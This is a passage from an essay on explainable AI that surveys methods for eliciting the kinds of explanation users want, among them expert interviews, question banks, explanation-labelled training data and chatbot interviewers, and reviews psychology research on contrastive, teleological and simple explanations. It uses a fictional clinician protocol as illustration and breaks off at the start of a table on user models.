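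So Naik and Turán are right that the tasks differ, but the difference depends on the set of candidate explanations. If the candidates all have the same form, as in MACHOP and PREF-XAI, the user's choices can't reveal her relevance relation at all. A preference study can reveal a good deal of it if the user can choose among several forms or reject them all, and is occasionally asked for her reasons. Preference comparisons can also help with the specification. By comparing diagrams of different sizes, a chemist could learn how large a diagram she can read, and the designer could then add that limit.

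## How have researchers found out what kinds of explanation people want?

Users who choose from a list can reveal only the relevance relations that someone thought to include. To find out what the list should contain, some researchers ask experts to explain something, then study how they do it. Others collect the questions that people have about a system, or have experts write down a reason for each decision in a training set. Language models can now conduct some of the interviews.

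### Listening to biologists explain

Naik and Turán give the MACH model as an example of how elicitation might work. Trujillo, Anderson and Pelaez (2015), who wanted to teach students to explain things the way researchers do, presented the model in *A Model of How Different Biology Experts Explain Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms*. They interviewed seven biologists at one American university, with 8 to 37 years of research experience in fields such as neurobiology, cancer and the structure of viruses. In interviews of 50 to 120 minutes, each biologist explained a mechanism from their own research to an interviewer who was also a biologist but worked in a different speciality.

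Trujillo and colleagues started from an existing account in which an explanation of a mechanism describes entities, such as proteins, what they do, and how they are organised in space and time. All seven biologists gave explanations of this kind. A cancer researcher, for example, described how a growth factor brings two receptors together, after which the receptors activate each other and other proteins can dock on them.

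This is the H, or "how", in MACH. The other letters stand for things the biologists also talked about but the original account had left out. M is for methods. A neurobiologist explaining how nerve cells fire kept describing what he would see with the electrode in different positions. A is for analogies, which include stories and diagrams. One biologist compared proteins that have interchangeable parts to Mr Potato Head. C is for context, such as the organism or the disease. A biologist who works on flies pointed out that some of his flies carry the same mutations as people with hereditary Parkinson's disease.

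All seven explanations contained all four components, and the last two interviews added no new themes. The presence of all four components is weaker evidence than it seems, because diagrams and graphs count as analogies and the interviewer asked at least one of the biologists to draw. The emphasis varied. The virus researcher stayed mostly at the level of molecules, while the cancer researcher said she didn't picture anything smaller than the double helix of DNA.

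The interviews are weaker evidence about purposes, because the way people explain something can differ from what they would accept as an answer. Trujillo and colleagues worded their opening instruction to get people to explain how mechanisms work and not why, but some of the biologists brought in purposes anyway. One said that a cell has to "know" which building block of RNA comes next, then corrected himself and explained that he often talks about cells as if they were people, although it isn't very scientific. A designer who counted his statements would include purposes among the kinds of explanation on offer, but this biologist might well object to being given one.

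The "how" component is the easiest to turn into a specification. A statement $A$ bears $R$ to the topic if it describes entities whose interactions produce the change in question. Suppose a chemist's neural network classifies a molecule as toxic. "It contains this group of atoms" wouldn't be an answer under this $R$, because it leaves out what the group does inside a cell. A network trained only on molecular structures and toxicity labels probably doesn't contain that information, so the designer would learn early that he can't meet the request from the network alone.

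The other components suit a checklist better than a relation. Trujillo and colleagues wrote a checklist of nine questions, such as whether the explanation considers the data behind it and whether it covers several levels of biological organisation. *Exploring the MACH Model's Potential as a Metacognitive Tool* (Trujillo, Anderson and Pelaez, 2016) used the model to guide undergraduates in explaining mechanisms. Another item on the checklist is whether the story "makes sense". A student can judge that for her own story, but a program would need a more precise test.

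The biologists were also explaining cells, not the output of a computer model. Naik and Turán think it is important to distinguish explaining a model from explaining what it models. A biologist who would explain toxicity to a colleague by describing a mechanism might only want to know which atoms the network relied on. Someone has to ask her about the network to find out what she wants explained.

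### Collecting users' questions

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, studied context-aware systems, which adapt to things such as the user's location or activity. They showed more than 200 participants examples of a system's behaviour with different types of explanation ("why", "why not", "how to" and "what if"), and tested how well the participants understood the system. According to the summary in *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019), why and why-not explanations best promoted understanding and trust. The experiment measured which explanations helped people, not which ones they would have asked for. In a second study that year, Lim and Dey had members of the public write questions about imaginary context-aware applications, and sorted the questions into types that included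 the same four.

Later studies by Lim and Dey found that people with the same goal may ask different questions. Someone who wants to know how a mobile app will behave in a new situation can ask what it would do, or she can act out the situation and then ask why the app did what it did. Lim and colleagues add that a person who asks why may only want to know what inputs the system has. The refused loan applicant might similarly ask "why was I refused?" when she wants to know what the bank has on file about her. So the wording of a question is a clue to $R$ but isn't enough to determine it.

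Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, made a list of questions about machine learning, the XAI Question Bank. They wrote down the questions that existing explanation methods could answer and sorted them into six types, including "why", "why not" and "what if". Drawing on earlier work, they added three more types, about the system's training data, output and performance. They then interviewed 20 designers and other user-experience staff at IBM about what the users of their products wanted to know.

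The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 belonged to the nine categories. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 others, such as a request for a summary of an article, because they made sense only for a particular product. The remaining 24 led to five new forms of question. So the original categories covered about 84 per cent of the questions that could apply to AI products in general. This figure may be too high, because the designers discussed cards showing the categories during the interviews, and the total included questions raised at any point.

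The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top, and they put questions about the system's performance near the bottom. They mentioned only three questions about what would change an output. Liao and colleagues note that few commercial products offered such explanations, and that demand may grow when people know they exist.

Some of the designers' remarks are more informative about $R$ than the categories are. One designer, who worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries, said its users need to know whether the cause is the weather, which they can't change, or something they could fix with a phone call. Another said that people who analyse natural resources already reason by analogy, so similar past examples suit them. A third complained that LIME might attribute a poor sales forecast for a pair of trousers to their boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would sell better.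 All of these users could start by asking why, but the first group wants a cause they can act on, the second a precedent and the third a contrast.

### From the question to the method

A designer who knows what type of question users ask still has to choose a method that answers it. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) provides a guide for making this choice. The table shows part of the guide, with each question as the loan applicant would ask it.

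| Type | The applicant's question | Explanations that the guide suggests | Example methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why was I refused? | The features that mattered most; a rule that the case fits; similar cases with the same result | LIME, SHAP, Anchors, ProtoDash |
| Why not | Why wasn't I approved? | The changes required for approval; typical approved cases | CEM, ProtoDash |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | Features that would alter the result if they changed; nearly identical cases with a different result | CEM, counterfactuals |
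| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the result? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the same result | CEM, Anchors |
| What if | What if I owed 10,000? | The result after that change | What-If Tool |

The guide is most useful when a user's question nearly determines the relevance relation. A user who asks "What would get me approved?" has specified the alternative and wants a change that would bring it about. But for "why" questions the guide suggests a cause, a rule and a precedent, which are different relevance relations, so a designer who knows only that users ask why still doesn't know which kind of explanation to build.

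Liao, Pribić and colleagues therefore recommend following up by asking users why they would ask a given question and what a good answer would look like. The second question is close to a direct request for $R$.

They tried the process with a team building a model to predict which patients were at risk of events such as unplanned hospital admissions. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. The first half of each interview was about how the clinicians currently assess risk and how an AI system might help. The interviewers then asked what the clinicians would want to understand about such a system, and collected 54 questions.

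All nine clinicians asked why a patient was at risk, and six asked how they could reduce the risk. Five asked about the training data and four about performance. In the IBM designers' account, by contrast, performance came near the bottom and hardly anyone asked what would change an output. The products were different, so we can't conclude that the designers misjudged their own users. The interviewers also asked the clinicians what they would need to know to "trust or feel comfortable using" the system, which invites questions about data and performance.

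Each person asked between 3 and 12 questions, and the clinician who asked 12 had worked extensively with AI. People who know little about a system may ask few questions about it, regardless of what they need to know. Sovrano and Vitali make a similar point about university lectures, where students new to a subject can't ask useful questions until the lecturer has given an overview. Liao and colleagues suggest that teams that can interview only a few users let them pick relevant questions from the XAI Question Bank.

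The clinicians' reasons for asking were more informative than their questions. Some who asked why a patient was at risk wanted to find something about the patient they might have missed. Others wanted to choose the next step in the patient's care, decide whether to spend more time on the case, or judge whether the prediction was reliable. These purposes call for different answers. If the model relied on a typing error in the patient's record, a clinician judging its reliability needs to know, but one choosing a treatment can't use the error as a reason for the choice.

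Sorting questions into types can also hide what the person wanted. One clinician asked what had been done for patients with the same risk profile who did well, because general guidelines weren't personal enough. Liao and colleagues classified this as a "how to be that" question, and for such questions the team chose CEM, a method that finds the features whose change would most alter a prediction. But CEM doesn't supply the precedents she had asked for.

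### An answer that nobody could use

The team's first design listed the factors whose absence would lower the patient's predicted risk the most. In the mock-up these included a mood disorder and a past visit to the emergency department, which nobody can undo. Comparing the design with what the clinicians had said they needed reminded the team of one participant's objection that she couldn't start calling everyone born in July.

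The engineers then stopped the method from suggesting features that nobody can change. With the help of medical experts, they also linked common factors to actions a clinician could take. For example, the screen offered quitting programmes next to smoking and a way to order the vaccine next to the risk of pneumonia. In effect, they began with an $R$ of "would lower the predicted risk if it were absent", and after seeing a bad candidate they added "and a clinician can change it, in a way we can name".

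CEM finds changes that lower the model's prediction, but the clinician wants to lower the patient's risk. If the model had learned that patients who get many blood tests tend to end up in hospital, cancelling the tests would lower the predicted risk without making the patient healthier. The specification would also have to require that the factor is a cause of the illness and not just of the prediction, which nobody can check by looking at the model.

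Liao and colleagues leave out the final system and the last round of user research because they are proprietary, so the published case shows how a team can arrive at a specification but not whether clinicians did better with the resulting system. Other evidence is also thin. The Question Bank came from interviews with designers rather than with the people who use their products, and *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used it to study users' needs empirically.

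### Reasons as training data

It may be easier for an expert to give a reason for one decision than to say what kind of reason she generally wants. The TED method, which Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) introduced in *TED*, takes advantage of this. Training data normally pairs each case with the correct decision, and TED adds an explanation. For the refused loan, a record might look like this:

| Income | Debts | Time in job | Decision | Reason |
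|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 18,000 | 14 months | refuse | 7: debts too high for so short a work record |

In the simplest version, the designer joins the decision and the reason into a single label, such as "refuse-7", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict these labels. For a new applicant, the classifier might predict "refuse-4", which the program splits into a refusal and the text of reason 4.

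This lets the experts use whatever relation between reasons and decisions they like without defining it. Each record gives one example of the relation by pairing a reason with the decision it supports, and the classifier extends the relation to new cases. The reasons can even be justifications, because the experts contribute what they know about lending.

The system can only give reasons from the experts' list. It can't explain why the bank refused the loan instead of offering a smaller one unless the experts had that contrast in mind when they wrote the reasons. The reason it gives may also be unfaithful, since the classifier could predict "refuse-7" from the applicant's postcode if people there tend to have high debts and short work records. The applicant learns what an expert would probably have said about a case like hers, which isn't the same as how the model decided.

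Hind and colleagues tried the method on tic-tac-toe and on loan repayment. It predicted the explanations very accurately without making the decisions less accurate. But the explanations in these tests came from rules, not experts, so a classifier could learn them as easily as the decisions. Real experts are likely to be less consistent. If two loan officers give different reasons for the same refusal, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may reason by different standards. The designer should find out which before training a model on both.

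### Surveys, focus groups and chatbots

Liao and colleagues say that a team could collect questions through interviews, focus groups or open-ended surveys, but they don't compare these methods. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) compare them in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements? A Comparison of Interviews, Focus Groups, and Surveys*. At a large German IT consulting company, they used two focus groups, 18 interviews and a survey with 188 participants to ask people what they needed explained about a web-based personnel system. The survey collected the most needs overall, but many were repeats. Interviews found the most distinct needs per participant and for the time spent. Obaidi and colleagues recommend combining surveys and interviews.

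The researchers also varied when participants saw a taxonomy of explanation needs. Participants came up with more needs, and more varied ones, when they saw it later. This suggests that designers should let users list their own questions before showing them the Question Bank. The result may not carry over to black-box models, since people who use personnel software might mostly want to know how to get something done. Counting needs also doesn't show how well any of the three methods reveals what would satisfy those needs, and researchers can't easily use a survey to ask follow-up questions about what a good answer would look like.

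A language model can ask follow-up questions and costs much less than a human interviewer. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model interview people about what they wanted in three areas, including which articles to recommend and when an act is morally acceptable. The model asked open-ended questions or made up borderline cases for them to judge. Participants' replies were often more informative than instructions they wrote or examples they labelled. Participants also reported that the interviews took less effort and brought up considerations they hadn't anticipated.

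Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, tested a chatbot that interviews people about what new software should do. In 33 simulated interviews, it made about as many mistakes as human interviewers do and found a large share of the requirements. Simulated interviews are a reasonable test of interviewing technique, but they can't show whether a real user, such as a busy doctor, would tell the chatbot what she needs.

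Neither study was about explanations. The borderline cases look especially promising for finding $R$, because a model could quickly write a dozen statements that almost answer a clinician's question and ask her which ones actually answer it. The main danger is that the chatbot will suggest the answer. If it asks "so would you like to know which factors contributed most?", a user who has never thought about the matter may agree. Someone should check the transcript to see whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned the kind of explanation that ends up in the specification.

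### An illustration: one clinician and one diagnosis

The following protocol combines these methods. It is only an illustration, and the patient, the model and the clinician's replies are all fictional.

A hospital has a model that ranks possible diagnoses from a patient's record. A 58-year-old man is breathless three weeks after a knee operation, with a pulse of 112, a slight fever and a clear chest X-ray. The model ranks pulmonary embolism (a clot in a lung artery) above pneumonia. The designer meets a clinician who would have guessed pneumonia.

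Before he shows her any explanations, he asks five questions:

1. What will you do next, and what could change your mind?
2. Which diagnosis did you expect the model to put first?
3. What do you want to know about this result, and why?
4. What would a good answer look like?
5. How would you explain the diagnosis to a colleague?

Suppose she says she has to decide whether to order a scan tonight. She expected pneumonia because of the fever, and wants to know why the model's answer was different. He now has the topic, "the model puts embolism first", and a contrast class with one alternative, "the model puts pneumonia first". He also has a first idea of $R$, since she says a good answer would point to something she can check in the notes.

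He then shows her the following statements in random order. For each one, he asks whether it answers her question and, if not, what is wrong with it. He waits until she has judged them all before asking which of the accepted ones she likes best.

| Candidate | What it offers | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The operation, the pulse and the fever affected the embolism score most." | A cause, without a contrast | No. It doesn't tell me why embolism beat pneumonia. |
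| "If the X-ray had shown shadowing, the model would have put pneumonia first." | A contrast with pneumonia | Yes. |
| "The model puts embolism first whenever there is a recent operation, a pulse over 100 and a clear X-ray." | A rule | No. I can't tell which of those made the difference here. |
| "Of the 40 most similar past patients, 29 had an embolism and 6 had pneumonia." | Precedents | No, but I'd like to see it. |
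| "Clots form more easily after an operation and can travel to the lungs." | A medical mechanism | Yes. |
| "The model gave embolism the highest score." | A restatement of the result | No. |
| "The model is right about 88 per cent of patients." | Its performance | No. |

The designer expects her to reject the last two. If she accepts either, she may have misunderstood the task or be judging whether the statements are true, so he should explain the task again before relying on her other verdicts. She would also like to see the precedents, but they don't answer her question, so he couldn't have relied on her preferences alone.

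He needs to follow up on the medical mechanism by telling her that it comes from a textbook and that nobody knows whether the model uses anything like it. If she still accepts it, she wants an explanation of the illness. If she withdraws her approval because she already knew about clots and wanted to know what information the model had used, the specification must require explanations to be faithful to the model.

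He also shows her a longer version of the answer about the X-ray and a shorter version of the rule. Her verdicts don't change, so she probably wasn't judging by length. But she loses patience with an answer that mentions five findings, and they agree on a limit of three.

Now he can write down $R$. Let $x$ be the patient's record and $f(x)$ the diagnosis that the model puts first. Let $S$ be a set of findings in the record, and let $x_{S\to v}$ be the same record with those findings changed to the values $v$. An answer $A$ has the form "if the findings in $S$ had been $v$, the model would have put pneumonia first", and $R(A,\langle P,X\rangle)$ holds when

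$$f(x_{S\to v})=\text{pneumonia},\qquad f(x_{T\to v})=\text{embolism for every smaller set } T\subset S,\qquad |S|\le 3$$

The first condition requires the changes to be enough to reverse the order. The second requires that all of them be needed, so the explainer can't pad the answer with findings that made no difference. The designer adds in words that $v$ must be a value doctors see in patients with pneumonia, because a pulse of 5 might also change the model's output. A program can test the three conditions by running the model at most eight times for each candidate, once for every subset of $S$, including the empty one.

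To check the specification, he takes some new patients, writes several candidate explanations for each and predicts which ones she will accept. One reads, "If the X-ray had come from a fixed machine instead of a portable one, the model would have put pneumonia first." It meets the whole specification, so he predicts she will accept it. She says this is no reason to think the patient has an embolism, but she would certainly want to know it, because she would stop trusting the result.

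It is better for the designer to record a second why-question, "why should I doubt this result?", with its own relation $R$, and to show findings like the portable machine under that heading. If he instead required every finding to have medical significance, the explainer would leave out the model's reliance on the type of machine, or would find nothing to report. After recording the second question, he tests both relations on more patients and revises them until he can predict most of the user's verdicts.

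## What does psychology say about the explanations people accept?

A designer learns about only one clinician from each interview. Psychologists have put similar choices to hundreds of people, changing one feature of the question or the answer to see whether judgments change. The designer can use their results to make a first guess about a user he hasn't met.

People don't accept every cause of something as an explanation for it. In an example from Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), someone who wonders why a pie crust is soggy may accept an answer about how it was baked but reject one about the big bang, even though the big bang is presumably also a cause.

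### Guessing the unstated contrast

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "because that's where the money is." The asker wanted to know why he robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg use this story to introduce a problem that Tim Miller raised in his 2019 survey of what the social sciences can teach AI researchers about explanation. They say Miller thought the contrastive nature of explanations was perhaps the most important lesson. Naik and Turán cite the same survey for a warning that it may be difficult to elicit the contrast case from a person.

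Besch and Gerstenberg recruited 200 people in the United States and wrote fifteen short scenes to find out how listeners fill the gap. In one scene, Sally opens the window, although only Frank wants cooler air and turning on the air conditioning would work better. One group of about 50 people read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the asker meant: why Sally instead of Frank, why she opened it instead of leaving it shut, or why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning.

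Three other groups read the same scenes without the question. One group, who didn't know what Sally had done, said what could happen next. Another said which alternative was closest to what happened, and the last said what could have happened instead.

The last group's answers best predicted which contrast people chose. Across the 45 options, they accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in how often people chose an option as the asker's meaning, against 37 per cent for closeness and 33 per cent for expectations formed beforehand. Besch and Gerstenberg think that the outcome itself changes which alternatives seem possible. Once we know that Sally acted, we may suppose she was doing Frank a favour, and then wonder why she chose the window. But some of the agreement may arise because "what could have happened instead?" is nearly a paraphrase of the question about the contrast.

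The designer can still use it. He had asked the clinician which diagnosis she expected, and after she has seen the model's ranking he could also ask, "What else could it have put first?" Besch and Gerstenberg also suspect that explainers tend towards contrasts they can answer. A designer with a good tool for counterfactuals should therefore be wary of interpreting "why" as a request for a counterfactual too often.

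Chatbots have to make the same guess. Besch and Gerstenberg put each scene to four language models fifty times. Llama 3.1 70B's most frequent choice matched the human favourite in twelve of the fifteen scenes, and GPT-5.2's matched it in ten. Two smaller models matched it in six and five, and random guessing would match it in about five. The models' choices also didn't follow reliably from their answers about what could have happened instead. Newer models may do better, but Besch and Gerstenberg's advice to state the contrast explicitly when talking to a chatbot takes little effort to follow.

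Even when a question states a contrast, its wording can affect the explanations people give. In *Explanation Generation*, participants answered "why" questions that compared two words, with the order of the words randomized. Their explanations related more closely to the word that came first and to the more familiar word. The same clinician might therefore answer "Why embolism rather than pneumonia?" and "Why not pneumonia rather than embolism?" differently.

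### "How?" or "what for?"

Even when the contrast is clear, a "why" question can be a request for either a mechanism or a purpose. In *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020) asked people how they understood "why" questions about different sorts of thing. People took "why" to mean "for what purpose?" for animals and artefacts, and "how?" for natural things that aren't alive. These readings match the explanations people prefer in each case.

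Adults and children accept purposes as explanations so readily that some researchers have called humans naturally unscientific. In *Understanding “Why”*, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2022) look instead at the question people think they are answering. Someone who takes "why?" to mean "what is it for?" will naturally approve of a purpose.

It is hard to say how people would interpret a "why" question about a model's output. The bank's software is an artefact, so the applicant might expect to learn what purpose the refusal serves. A chemist who asks why a network classified a molecule as toxic may be thinking of the molecule and expect a mechanism. The designer can avoid the problem by letting the user choose between "how did the model get this result?" and "what is this rule for?"

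In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey (2006) studied when adults accept a purpose as an explanation. They tested the philosopher Larry Wright's idea that a function explains something only if the thing is there because it has that consequence. On this view, we can say that we have eyes in order to see, because seeing helped eyes spread through the population, but not that rain exists for plants to grow, because the benefit to plants didn't cause the rain.

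In five experiments, participants accepted a function as an explanation only if it had helped to cause what they were explaining. Some participants understood the causes but also wanted the process to follow a general, predictable pattern. Lombrozo and Carey propose that explanations pick out information we can later use to predict and intervene. Similarly, the speaker in Harding and colleagues' model picks the cause that will help the listener act.

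A trained model may well meet both conditions. Training gives weight to time in a job because doing so reduced errors on past loans, so "the model counts time in a job because that helps it predict defaults" resembles the case of eyes. But training could give weight to capital letters for the same reason, if people who used them happened to repay more often. An explanation by purpose can therefore pass people's usual test without justifying the model's use of a feature.

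The wording of a candidate explanation can also create a preference. Lombrozo and Carey describe an experiment in which Keil asked children to choose between two reasons why plants are green. One was that being green is better for the plants and helps there be more of them, and the other was that tiny parts mix to give the colour. Second graders preferred the purpose for plants but chose the mechanism when asked about emeralds. Deborah Kelemen objected that we mostly use "better for" and "helps" when talking about living things. In her own studies, which left out such phrases, children chose purposes for rocks too, such as that a rock is pointy to keep animals from sitting on it.

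Learning what something is for may also make people less curious about how it works. *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* reports five studies with 843 participants, who relied less on mechanism in judging explanations when they had information about function. They were also more likely to accept a scientifically unwarranted purpose if a thing's form suited it, as a long tail suits balance. Likewise, a user who hears a neat purpose for part of a model may forget to ask whether the model works that way.

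### One disease or two

Ruth Byrne's 2023 survey of human explanatory reasoning, written for explainable AI, covers people's preference for simple explanations. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured how much probability people will give up for a simpler explanation, which she defined as one that names fewer causes.

Lombrozo asked participants to imagine being a doctor on the planet Zorg, which has 750 aliens. One alien, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. When asked for the most satisfying explanation without being told how common the diseases were, 96 per cent of participants chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

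That is a sensible choice if the diseases are rare and about equally common. So she gave another 144 students the number of aliens with each disease. Suppose that 50 have Tritchet's syndrome, 268 have Morad's disease and 280 have a Humel infection. If the last two occur independently, then

$$P(\text{Tritchet's})=\frac{50}{750}\approx 0.067,\qquad P(\text{Morad's and Humel})=\frac{268}{750}\times\frac{280}{750}\approx 0.133$$

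The single disease and the pair of diseases would each be certain to cause both symptoms, so the symptoms don't favour either explanation. For participants given odds of 1:2, the pair therefore remained twice as probable as the single disease, yet 67 per cent of them chose the single disease.

The table shows five of the eight sets of figures that Lombrozo used. The fourth column gives the share of people who would choose one disease if choices matched the odds. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment with 108 people, who watched aliens being tested instead of reading totals.

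| Odds, one disease to two | Aliens with the one disease | Aliens expected to have both others | Share matching the odds | Share who chose one disease | Share in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 50 | 56 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 50 | 73 | 41% | 61% | not tested |
| 1:2 | 50 | 100 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 50 | 504 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo summarised the students' choices with a curve. If $s$ is the share who choose one disease, we can write it as

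$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=a+b\,\ln\frac{P(\text{one disease})}{P(\text{two diseases})}$$

Choices that matched the odds would give $a=0$ and $b=1$. Lombrozo found that $a$ was about 1.31 and $b$ about 0.80, which wasn't reliably different from 1. So the students as a group gave the odds roughly the right weight, but they also had a preference for a single disease that multiplied the odds of choosing it by $e^{1.31}$, or about 3.7, which she rounds to 4.

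Multiplying the odds by 4 turns 1:2 into 2:1, or 67 per cent, exactly what she observed. It turns 1:10 into 4:10, or 29 per cent, below the 39 per cent who chose one disease. The curve reaches one half when two diseases are about five times ($e^{1.31/0.80}$) as probable as one. The two-disease explanation therefore needs to be roughly four or five times as probable before half the group will choose it.

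Matching the odds is a lenient standard, because someone who always picked the more probable explanation would never choose one disease at 1:2. Each student made only one choice, so we can't tell from the percentages whether most people share a fourfold bias or a minority chooses one disease at almost any odds.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain much of this. When Lombrozo set a problem that required the same calculation, 69 per cent got it right, and those who did were hardly less likely than the others to choose one disease. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) discuss the possibility that people assume diseases are rare, which would make having one more likely than having two.

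About half the students said they had chosen the more probable explanation, including some who had chosen the less probable one. So a user may sincerely tell a designer that she wants the most probable explanation, then reject it because it has too many parts.

Telling people the answer to the calculation helped a lot. In a further experiment at odds of 2:3, Lombrozo told participants that about 73 aliens had both diseases, and the share who chose one disease fell from 61 to 17 per cent. Asking other participants for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one reduced the share only to 46 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. A diagnostic model that reports possible heart failure and possible pneumonia should therefore show the probability that the patient has both, so that the clinician doesn't have to work it out from two separate figures.

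Choosing an explanation may also change what people remember. In the repeat, Lombrozo asked participants after they had chosen how common each disease was. At 1:2, those who had chosen the one-disease explanation put its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while the others put it at 8 per cent. The true figure was about 7 per cent. The gap appeared only at odds where the one-disease explanation was improbable, so Lombrozo thinks the choice distorted the memory and not the reverse. This is a good reason to ask a user what she expects before showing her any candidate explanations.

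Later work has found limits to the preference. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults. Their preference was strongest when they chose between one cause and two to explain two independent effects, as on Zorg. It was modest when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under a different causal structure. People also have a reason to like complex explanations, which often account for the data better, as Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) point out in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*.

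How we count causes also matters. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes the total number of causes in an explanation from the number left unexplained, and people seem to care about the second number. Suppose an illness made the loan applicant borrow money and change jobs. An explanation that mentions the illness, the debts and the new job has three causes, but only the illness is unexplained. One that mentions just the debts and the job has two causes, both unexplained. The designer and the clinician agreed to allow at most three findings in an explanation, but they may have needed to limit the unexplained causes instead.

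Readers also can't tell from a short explanation what it leaves out. Neuroscience News reports that Vrantsidis concluded from more recent work with Lombrozo that people should consider causes that are absent or unmentioned. The bank could tell the applicant that her debts lowered her score and that her income didn't.

### The same explanation for a different task

If explanations are meant for later use, how people judge them should depend on what they are about to do. *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested this with 412 people and sixteen invented organisms and objects. One was the glenta, a microorganism whose light-seeking receptors make it rise to the ocean's surface by day, where it replenishes its oxygen.

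Participants rated, from 1 to 9, explanations for why an organism called a glenta rises to the surface. The explanations cited its kind (glentas do that), its mechanism (the receptors) or its purpose (the oxygen), or were circular (some things can rise to the surface). All participants had read the same facts, but they expected to be given different information next for predicting whether a new organism rises. Some expected to learn its species, others its internal workings, and others its needs.

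| Participants expected to predict from | Kind | Mechanism | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 |
| Internal workings | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| Needs | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 |

People rated all three kinds of explanation higher with the matching task than with the other two on average. Thinking about mechanisms also seems to lower people's ratings of purposes, and vice versa. People thinking about needs rated mechanisms 0.8 points lower than people thinking about internal workings, who rated purposes 0.9 points lower than the needs group. People thinking about species rated both highly.

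The task might have changed the contrast class that participants had in mind, so Vasilyeva and colleagues stated the contrast in their next experiment, in which 496 people acted as museum assistants. One question was why a refrigerator lowers its temperature when food is about to go bad, as opposed to not lowering it. Assistants whose job was to find out how things come about rated mechanisms 7.29 and purposes 6.90, while those whose job was to identify functions rated mechanisms 6.19 and purposes 7.52. The contrast was the same for everyone, so it couldn't explain the difference, which Vasilyeva and colleagues think came from the relevance relation. They excluded another 317 people who failed a memory check, so the result describes careful readers.

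In a third experiment, 246 people played a game. They rated mechanisms 7.97 when they learned from it that causes were the better clue to an object's features, and 6.78 when they learned that functions were. Their ratings of purposes didn't change significantly. Only drawing attention to causes or functions had no effect, though this result didn't differ significantly from the effect of teaching people which clue was better.

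These ratings may not show a change in $R$. Participants who were focused on functions still gave mechanisms more than 6 out of 9, whereas circular explanations scored about 2. They seem to have counted both mechanisms and purposes as answers but preferred one. To check this, an experimenter would also have to ask participants whether each statement answers the question.

Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen's theory puts no limit on $R$. Vasilyeva and colleagues suggest that a person's task could supply one. But this limit would presumably not exclude astrological explanations for an astrologer whose task is to cast horoscopes.

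Vasilyeva and colleagues gave each participant only one task, so they didn't observe anyone's answers change between tasks. But they assigned the tasks at random, so the same people would probably have answered differently with another task. A clinician deciding whether to order a scan may want to know which finding led the model to predict embolism, but when she later reviews the model as part of a committee, she may want to know what its inputs are for.

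### From averages to one user

The task has a small effect compared with the differences between people. In the glenta experiment, changing the task shifted the average rating of mechanisms by at most 0.8 points, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6. A designer would therefore probably learn more about a user by asking her to judge a few examples than by finding out what she is about to do.

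The experimental materials also differ from what a clinician or a loan officer works with. Lombrozo invented sore minttels so that students couldn't use what they already believed about symptoms, whereas a clinician who has seen hundreds of breathless patients will use everything she knows. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes a more realistic study, in which Zemla and colleagues took explanations of history, law, public health and social policy from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm 5". Participants rated their overall quality and attributes such as simplicity, coherence and apparent truth. This is one of the studies in which people sometimes preferred more complex explanations.

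What people prefer on average is still a reasonable starting point for a new user. The designer can guess that the user is comparing the model's answer with whatever answer she thinks it could have given instead. He can begin with a mechanism if she is going to change something, or with a rule's purpose if she is deciding whether the rule is worth keeping. He can offer one cause first, unless several together are much more probable, in which case he should show her the probabilities.

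The experiments are perhaps more useful for showing what could spoil an interview. For example, an interviewer who wants to know whether a loan applicant is asking for a cause or a purpose should offer two explanations that are otherwise the same.

| What to hold fixed | How to do it with the applicant |
|---|---|
| The contrast | Say "refused instead of approved" every time, in that order |
| The sense of "why" | Ask "how did this happen?" or "what is this for?" |
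| The number of causes | Compare one cause with one purpose, not with a list |
| Probability | Tell her how certain each statement is, or make them equally certain |
| Wording | Don't let only one candidate "help" or "protect" somebody |
| Her expectations | Record them before she sees any candidates |
| Her task | Tell her to suppose that she will apply again next year |

Then he should change the last row and ask again, telling her to suppose she is going to complain to the regulator. If she now accepts different statements as answers, he needs a separate $R$ for each task. If she accepts the same ones but ranks them differently, he needs only one $R$ and has to change only the order in which he presents the answers.

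## What must a system know about its user in order to explain?

An interviewer can ask the loan applicant a new question whenever her task changes, but a program that explains thousands of refusals has to rely on what it has stored about each applicant. Designers call this stored information a user model. A full user model has five parts, and an explanation can fail if any one of them is missing.

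| Part of the user model | For the refused applicant | What the bank may do without it |
|---|---|---|
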